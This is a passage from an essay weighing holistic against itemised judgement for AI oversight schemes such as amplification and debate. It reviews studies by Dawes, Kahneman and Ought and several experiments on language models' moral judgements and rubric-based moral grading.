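A small version shows why. Suppose each dimension is either 1 or 3:

| Dimensions with a value of 3 | Sum | True value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3 | 3 |
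| One | 5 | 7 |
| Two | 7 | 15 |
| Three | 9 | 27 |

Across the eight possible ellipses, the correlation is again 0.97. The sum gets the distances between the ellipses wrong but ranks the ellipses correctly, because increasing any dimension always increases the value. Dawes calls such relationships conditionally monotone, meaning that a higher value on each variable predicts a better outcome, whatever the values of the others. He says linear models, which multiply each variable by a fixed weight and add the results, work well under this condition.

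Holists deny that moral reasons always meet this condition, since they think reasons can change direction. But a sum can predict well even then, if changes of direction are rare. Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 equally often, and the right verdict has the same sign except in a fraction d of cases, where it has the opposite sign. The correlation between the feature and the right verdict is

1 − 2d

The correlation is 0.96 if the feature reverses in 2% of cases, and zero if it reverses in half of them, at which point the feature is useless on its own. So a correlation of about 0.96 could come from features that never reverse but combine in a complicated way, or from one that occasionally reverses completely. For example, a property manager could use a sum that is right about 98 promises in a hundred but wrong in every case where an agent has deceived the tenant.

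A manager could also deal with some reversals before she adds anything up. Dawes gives experts credit for knowing which variables to look at and for coding them so that each has a clear direction. She does this when she records "made an honest promise" instead of "promised", although she needs to know about the threat to do so.

### Experts who see more than they can combine

Dawes thinks that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at putting it together. He compares the predictions of human judges with two simple formulas. One uses the weights that best reproduce each judge's own judgements, and the other gives every variable equal weight. These are the correlations with the correct answers:

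| Task | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Equal weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Predicting students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Predicting students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Predicting faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Estimating the value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

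Formulas built to imitate judges do better than the judges themselves. The usual explanation is that a formula applies the judge's general policy every time, while the judge is sometimes tired, distracted or swayed by something irrelevant.

This matters for the worry that H′, the model that imitates the person in iterated amplification, will miss her exceptions. If most of her exceptions were lapses, losing them would be an improvement. In Dawes's examples, researchers could check for lapses by comparing each judgement with a later diagnosis, a student's grades or a known formula. Nobody has such a standard for the tenant's promise, so it is hard to tell whether an exception there is a lapse or an insight.

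In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors recorded several features of each patient's biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival. Their separate observations contained information that was missing from their overall ratings.

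None of these tasks is moral. The closest Dawes comes to ethics is a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Policymakers told Hammond and Adelman that three things mattered about a bullet: how well it stops someone from shooting back, how likely it is to cause serious injury and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts rated bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted all three equally. The highest-scoring bullet was more effective than the one the police were using and less likely to injure people, and every side accepted it.

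This is a good example of the value of separating facts from values, but a weak test of addition. Any rule that rewards improvement, not just a sum, would favor a bullet that is better in every respect. Choosing the three dimensions also settled much of the moral question. Whether it is good that a bullet stops someone depends on whether the officer was right to shoot, which can't be rated as a property of the bullet.

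### Separate ratings and agreement

When there is no correct answer, researchers often measure whether raters agree. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) did this in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, after the US National Institutes of Health declined to have reviewers rate proposals criterion by criterion, saying that nobody had tested the method on scientific material. At scientific conventions, some participants gave each presentation one overall rating and others rated it on five criteria. Separate ratings produced more agreement in four of the six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of those. They also produced slightly more agreement about posters, but that difference could easily have been chance.

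More agreement is useful to a funding body, whose decisions should not depend on which reviewer reads a proposal, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were right about the science. *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses*, which Alpha Architect summarised in 2013, illustrates the difference with 115 people who evaluated their own jobs twice on 13 scales. Combining separate ratings by a fixed formula increased agreement between raters. But overall judgements were as stable over time as the combined ratings, and they matched the ratings of supervisors and professional job analysts equally well.

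A simple model of error explains how agreement can improve without much gain in accuracy. Suppose every rating misses the right value by a shared error b, plus a random error with variance s² that differs from rating to rating. The expected squared error of an average of n ratings is

b² + s²/n

If b and s are both 1, the expected squared error is 2 for a single rating and 1.2 for the average of five. Adding more ratings can't bring it below 1, because averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the raters share, and neither does voting among the judges of a debate. For example, five workers who hear only about the tenant's promise could all give the same wrong rating.

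Research on grading is less favourable to separate ratings. Sievers (2023), in *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment*, says that educational researchers still disagree about whether rating by criteria or rating the whole is more reliable. Sadler, in a keynote talk on university assessment, argues that criteria chosen in advance have little theoretical support and often lead to unsound grades. He contrasts them with judging the whole first and explaining the judgement afterwards. A particularist might want the manager to proceed in a similar way, but Sadler is discussing the quality of students' work, not ethics.

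### Waiting before judging the whole

The best argument for rating the parts separately is that an early impression of the whole can distort how people see them. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) explains how this happens in job interviews. An interviewer quickly decides that a candidate is an extrovert, asks questions that tend to confirm it, and is slow to change her mind. She may also think that a man has leadership qualities because he is tall and has a deep voice.

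In 1956, Kahneman was working for the Israeli Army, where interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted their later success poorly. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old overall ratings. An interviewer's intuitive judgement was also useful if she made it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

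Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony recommend a similar procedure for business decisions. A company considering an acquisition first lists a few important questions. It then rates the deal on each question separately, using only the evidence on that topic, and the board discusses the deal as a whole only after seeing all the ratings. They advise against fixed weights, partly because these cannot account for interactions among the criteria. They also allow a discovery such as accounting fraud to end the discussion at once.

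This procedure is almost the same as the form of iterated amplification in which a person combines the answers. Raters have to judge each topic without considering the others, but the board sees every rating before it decides. As in amplification, it would help the property manager only if she had put the agent's conduct on her list of questions.

In what psychologists call a halo effect, an impression of one thing spills over into another, as when the tenant's late payments make the threat seem less serious. The manager's view of the promise also changes when she learns about the threat, but that change is sensitivity to context. An experiment that only measures whether one rating depends on another can't show whether rating the parts separately removed a bias or a moral insight.

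There is also little direct evidence for the business version. The article in MIT Sloan Management Review describes a venture capital firm whose members thought the procedure saved time and had improved several investments. Measurable effects, according to the article, would take years to assess. The army's result is better evidence, though predicting who will make a good soldier is not a moral judgement.

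### Ought's trials with film reviews

The experiment closest to the oversight schemes is Ought's trial of factored evaluation, in which people checked the steps of an argument about a film review they had not read. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said the aim was to test, using people instead of machine learning, whether amplification, debate and related methods were viable.

The main analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 individual judgements. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When they had to guess, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. With the full arguments, which averaged just over four steps, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones.

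After seeing the data, Ought chose the settings that gave this result. One setting determined which of the several judgements of a step counted, and the other determined how high that judgement had to be for the step to pass. The best combination relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step. Using the median judge and a pass mark of 75% reduced accuracy to 55%. Accuracy depended this heavily on the settings because people disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. On average, they rated most of the false claims as more likely true than false.

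Requiring every step to pass also makes it hard for a sound argument to be accepted. If judges accept a sound step 85% of the time, independently of the other steps, they accept a sound four-step argument only 52% of the time. This is a general problem with chains of uncertain judgements, and it would arise even if no fact changed the significance of another.

Other errors look more like the ones particularists predict. In one argument, the conclusion was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that he stressed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. Both made the conclusion sound likely, but he was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. No supporting claim connected his excitement to the politics, and the judges did not notice the gap. The opposing expert could not point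 it out because the rules allowed only quotations. Under one of its settings, the method wrongly accepted a claim in nine cases, and in eight of them judges had overlooked missing evidence of this sort.

The method also rejected true claims when the evidence lay in the overall effect of a passage. One review describes a woman called Ruth, who deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a smoke-belching truck, and has a stranger spoil the plot of her book. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. An agent's ten small acts of intimidation would be hard to convey through short quotations for the same reason.

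Ought expected larger arguments and freer rebuttals to help, and it seems likely that both would. We can't tell from the trial whether dividing the work was better than having one person read everything, because no ordinary participant read the whole review. Only the experts who supplied the correct answers did. A moral version would face a harder problem, since people who had read the tenant's entire file might still disagree about what the manager should do.

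## Experiments with AI systems: moral context and itemised grading

Language models change their moral verdicts when the details of a case change. This is mildly encouraging for a property manager who wants her AI adviser to notice a false threat, but it is weak evidence for holism, because a verdict can also change when a new reason is added to others whose weights stay fixed. Experiments that split moral judgements into items have had mixed results. Two come close to comparing a divided judgement with a judgement of the whole case, but none of the experiments below has a worker judge one part of a moral case without seeing the rest.

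### How context changes a model's verdict

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 short dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law". In one of them, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. An AI model, GPT-4o, rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways, and the researchers checked the results by hand:

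* Consequences: killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
* Emotion: a recording includes the hostages' terrified screams.
* Relationship: the hostages are the decision-maker's own family.

Sauter and Schirmer tested every version on 22 models, accessed in November 2025, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered each version sixty times, across three question wordings and both orders of the options, because such details can affect a model's answer. Nearly all the models broke the rule more often in the rewritten versions, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, consequences had the largest effect and relationship the smallest.

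Both holists and atomists would expect these shifts. If saving one's family is a further reason to kill the gang leader, adding it to a fixed list of reasons raises the total weight in favour of killing. Detecting an interaction between consequences and relationship would also require a version of the dilemma with both details. Sauter and Schirmer did not include one, and they acknowledge that their design cannot reveal interactions. They also chose details they expected to favour breaking the rule, so there was little chance of observing a reason change direction.

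One result even looks additive. Across the 22 models, the rate of rule-breaking in the emotional versions was roughly

new rate = 0.12 + 0.87 × original rate

A model that broke the rule 30% of the time in the original dilemmas would break it about 38% of the time in the emotional ones, and a model that started at 50% would reach about 56%. The increase is fairly similar whatever the starting point. But these rates are averages over many dilemmas, so they could hide a detail that is decisive in one dilemma and irrelevant in another. The results for separate rules show some sign of this. Making the person who benefits a relative or friend raised rule-breaking by about 16 percentage points for the rule against depriving someone of pleasure, but only by about 4 points for the rule against killing. This difference could be an interaction between closeness and the rule, or it could come from the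 particular dilemmas, which were different for each rule.

Sauter and Schirmer did not test whether morally irrelevant additions also change the verdict, and they list this as a limitation. If a sentence about the colour of the gang's van shifted the models' verdicts by three points, some of their apparent moral sensitivity would be a reaction to extra text.

In a further experiment, the researchers measured how the internal activity of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, differed between the original and rewritten dilemmas. They averaged the difference over about a hundred dilemmas, then added or subtracted that average while the model answered 32 new ones. Adding it strengthened the effect of context, and subtracting it removed the effect. Since the same average worked on new dilemmas, the results suggest that this model treats a factor such as closeness in much the same way from case to case,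 as it might treat a default reason. A developer could use this method to make a model more or less sensitive to context, but would still have to decide how sensitive it should be.

### Whether models and people respond to the same details

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about twenty of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each dilemma. Willingness to break the rule rose by 8 percentage points for consequences, 11 for emotion and 12 for relationship, the reverse of the models' order. But the human order may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 4 to 13 points for consequences and from 5 to 19 for relationship. Sauter and Schirmer also told people to go with their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotion and family ties.

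More importantly, a model can agree with people about the original dilemmas but respond differently when those dilemmas are changed. The table shows how often five of the models agreed with people about the originals, and how closely each model's shifts matched people's across the twenty dilemmas. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same dilemmas produced the largest shifts in both the model and people.

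| Model | Agreement on originals | Correlation: consequences | Correlation: emotion | Correlation: relationship |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small model based on Mistral 7B, agreed with people on only seven of the twenty originals, but it matched their reactions to consequences and emotion better than GPT-4o mini did.

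Models that agree more with people about the originals also tend to shift their judgements somewhat more like people do, though there are many exceptions. In the published figures for all 22 models, the correlation between agreement on the originals and the match in shifts is about 0.42 for consequences, 0.47 for emotion and 0.34 for relationship.

The survey is also too small to rank the dilemmas well. If it divided people evenly, about 33 of them judged each version. Chance alone would typically change the difference between two versions by about 12 percentage points, as much as the average shift. Even a perfect imitation of human judgement might therefore get a low correlation. Still, a manager should not assume that an adviser who judges ordinary promises well will also react properly to a false threat. She would have to test the adviser on pairs of cases that differ in the threat.

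Sauter and Schirmer describe some individual patterns that look more like holism. People hardly reacted to a family tie when it did not override a professional duty, but models often did. One could say that the professional role disables the family tie as a reason. In other dilemmas, which involved an explicit order, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were at risk, people reacted strongly to added details while the models barely reacted. These observations come from a few dilemmas, and people may sometimes have shown no reaction because nearly everyone already agreed.

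The standard throughout is agreement with a group of mostly young Europeans, but a shift can match their judgements without being morally right. Being more willing to break a rule for one's family might be proper loyalty or favouritism. If one of the manager's tenants were her cousin, she would probably not want an adviser that imitated this tendency.

### Learning which features matter for each action

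Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, built a system called COMETH that tries to learn how context changes people's judgements of an action. They collected 300 very short stories, fifty for each of six actions, and asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about what the character did. About seventeen people judged each story. COMETH then works as follows:

1. A language model identifies the action in each story, such as stealing.
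2. For each action, an algorithm groups together stories that people judged similarly. This produced between four and six groups per action.
3. The language model proposes neutral features that distinguish the groups, such as "late at night", and marks which stories have each feature.
4. The system learns how much weight to give each feature. To judge a new story, it scores each group by how well the story's features fit, and predicts the most common judgement in the group with the highest score.

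This is close to codified holism, the view that reasons can change direction in ways that a rule can state. COMETH learns separate weights for each action, so a feature can count differently for killing and for stealing. Within one action, each feature adds a fixed amount to a group's score, but this is less restrictive than it sounds. Suppose T is 1 if a tenant promised because of a false threat, and R is 1 if she repeated the promise after learning the truth. A system could treat her promise as having no force whenever

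2T − 2R − 1

is greater than zero. An honest promise gives −1, a promise under a false threat gives +1, and one that she later repeated gives −1 again. So a sum with a cut-off can represent both the disabler and the fact that removes it.

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority judgement in about 60% of stories, while the same language models matched it in about 30% when asked directly. This comparison probably overstates COMETH's advantage. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 8B failed to give one of the three permitted answers in 55% of stories. The largest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, always answered in the right format and averaged 45% when asked directly and 59% with COMETH. COMETH had also learned from people's judgements of other stories, which the models did not see when asked directly.

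The results vary greatly by action. The first two columns are averages for Qwen over several prompts. The last column gives COMETH's results using features that the researchers assigned by hand when they created the stories.

| Action | Qwen asked directly | COMETH with Qwen | COMETH with researchers' features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% | 44% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% | 74% |
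| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% | 90% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% | 94% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% | 32% |
| Lying for self-interest | 44% | 31% | 20% |

On lies and protests, Qwen did better by reading the whole story and giving a verdict than COMETH did by scoring a list of features, even though Qwen was given no human judgements. On killing, stealing and euthanasia, COMETH did much better. This is one of the few comparisons of itemised and whole-case moral judgement that use the same model. But only COMETH had human examples, so its gains may come more from those than from itemising. A fairer test would have given Qwen the same examples, or compared COMETH with simply guessing the most common judgement for each action.

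Some published examples suggest that the results on lying were poor because the language model marked the features badly, although a follower of McDowell might instead say that the lies people excuse share no neutral pattern. One story reads in full, "A father steals food to feed his starving children." The model marked it as having the features "From neighbors", "Snacks from cafeteria" and "Winter essentials". In another story, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The model marked "Armed attacker" as present, although the only weapon mentioned is the farmer's. Holism gives no reason to doubt factual questions like these, but a wrong answer can still decide the verdict.

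The last column also shows how much agreement depends on the choice of features. With the researchers' features, agreement about illegal protest rose from 54% to 94%, but agreement about killing to protect fell from 91% to 44%. Good weights help little if the list omits important features, and even the people who wrote the stories could not reliably predict which ones would matter.

COMETH therefore gives codified holism only modest support. It shows that a simple rule can capture a useful part of how context affects judgements of some actions. But the published list for stealing has 25 features for fifty stories, and several, such as "Bicycle for transport" and "Fruit from stall", seem to each describe a single story, which makes the list closer to a catalogue of cases than to a short principle. The language model also seems to have been given all fifty stories when it proposed the features,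 including those later used as tests, so results on entirely new stories could be worse.

A perfect score was probably impossible in any case, because ten of the seventeen people who judged the farmer supported him, and another group of seventeen might well have split differently.

### Sub-questions with the whole case in view

An earlier experiment showed the model the whole story but divided the judgement into questions. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) used 148 stories about whether somebody may break a rule. Most people think a diabetic who urgently needs sugar may skip a queue, but a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours may not.

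Another set of stories is about a summer camp that bans jumping into the pool with a big splash. In some versions the ban protects children's artwork from the water, and in others it protects their art class from the noise. One child is so small that she makes a big splash but hardly any noise. When the ban was meant to protect the artwork, only 32% of people thought it was acceptable for her to jump. Her quietness would presumably be a much better excuse if the ban were about noise. The moral force of a feature can therefore depend on something else in the case, though the principle behind this example is short: a child may jump if it does not defeat the purpose of the ban.

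The model was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Jin and colleagues either asked it directly for a verdict or first asked it a series of questions about the purpose of the rule, whether the action was compatible with that purpose, and who stood to gain or lose. After these questions, they asked for a verdict "taking all these into account". Every prompt included the full story and all the earlier answers.

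The sub-questions raised accuracy only slightly, from 64.4% to 66.1%. A score that gives the model less credit for always choosing the same answer, the weighted F1 score, rose much more, from 53.9 to 64.5. The published averages make it possible to estimate what changed:

| | Asked directly | With sub-questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exceptions correctly allowed, out of 58 | 6 | 24 |
| Breaches wrongly allowed, out of 90 | 1 | 17 |

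When asked directly, InstructGPT forbade almost everything. The sub-questions led it to identify about eighteen more exceptions, but also to allow about sixteen more breaches that most people rejected. For the property manager, this would be like replacing an adviser who enforces nearly every promise with one who excuses more tenants, including some who should be held to their promises.

It is unclear whether the model's verdicts improved because it answered the sub-questions well. The model was 40% accurate on the question about a rule's purpose, and random guessing would have scored 37%. The questions may have helped mainly by reminding it that rules have exceptions.

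The experiment resembles a form of amplification in which every worker receives the whole file, and the particularist's objection does not apply to that form. The experiment therefore suggests that dividing a moral judgement into questions need not do harm, but it does not show what happens when workers lack context. It also cannot show whether the exceptions were justified, because its standard was the majority view of people in the United States.

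InstructGPT is very old for a language model, and many later models write out their reasoning without being told to. Sauter and Schirmer switched this feature off for their main results and report that switching it on made very little difference.

A list of reasons may also be a poor guide to how a model reached its verdict. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models from several companies 640 versions of the self-driving car dilemma and asked for reasons either before or after the decision. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into sixteen types. Reasons given before the decision appealed mostly to duties, such as treating people equally or protecting the vulnerable, while those given afterwards appealed mostly to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved.

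A supervisor who asks an AI system to itemise its reasons may thus get a different list depending on when she asks. This matters for schemes that check reasoning step by step, since the steps may be sound even if they didn't produce the verdict. The results don't establish which list is more accurate, if either is.

Samway and colleagues also found that models appealed to outcomes more when the two groups of potential victims differed in size. An atomist can easily explain this result, which may seem to show that the weight of outcomes depends on context. One can argue for saving the larger group only when the groups differ in size.

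### Grading moral reasoning point by point

*MoReBench* (2025), the largest of these attempts to itemise moral judgement, tests how well language models reason about ethics by grading arguments instead of actions. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion covers a single point about one dilemma and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score depends on the weighted total.

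The total is additive, but the experts write the criteria after reading the whole dilemma. For the tenant case, they could include "Recognises that the promise has no force because of the false threat", so a grader would not need to decide what a promise counts for in isolation. About a quarter of the criteria concern how an answer integrates the considerations and explains how they interact. The division of labour in *MoReBench* therefore suits a particularist fairly well, because the experts judge each case as a whole before anyone divides it. It also takes a lot of expert work, since each dilemma needs about 23 new criteria and a second expert reviews them.

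Adding up the points can still give a seriously flawed answer a high score. Suppose an answer about the tenant meets 22 criteria worth +2 each but misses the false threat, which has the maximum weight of +3. It gets 44 of 47 points, or about 94%, even though it may recommend the wrong action. An expert giving a single overall grade could fail the answer for that one omission. A rubric could do the same if some criteria were compulsory, but in this scoring system no single criterion can override the others.

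A total score also favours answers that mention many considerations. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so *MoReBench* includes a second score that adjusts for length. This only partly solves the problem, because even a short answer can list the false threat among fifteen considerations without stating that it determines how much the promise matters.

The grading seems reasonably reliable. Two experts checked answers from three 2025 models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1) against the criteria, and agreed with each other well beyond chance. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, which does most of the grading, scored at least 76 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with the experts. People and AI systems can therefore usually tell whether an answer makes a particular point, but it is harder to test whether the points together amount to good moral judgement.

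*MoReBench* includes a partial test. Experts wrote arguments of about 500 words on thirty of the dilemmas, deliberately making some poor, some average and some good. The total scores distinguished the three levels. A second group then wrote good arguments for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of good arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This result is desirable in a test of reasoning on questions with more than one defensible answer, but it is less helpful to a supervisor who needs a verdict. If two good arguments reached opposite conclusions, their total scores would give the supervisor almost no reason to prefer either. If both sides of the tenant case discussed the promise, the threat and the waiting renter with equal care, the manager would still have to decide whether the tenant should leave on Friday.

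More capable models will not necessarily make this easier. *MoReBench* reports that neither the usual relationship between a model's size and its performance nor its scores on mathematics, coding and science tests predicted how well it reasoned about the dilemmas. A developer who hopes stronger debaters will find the morally decisive point would therefore need to test them on moral cases.
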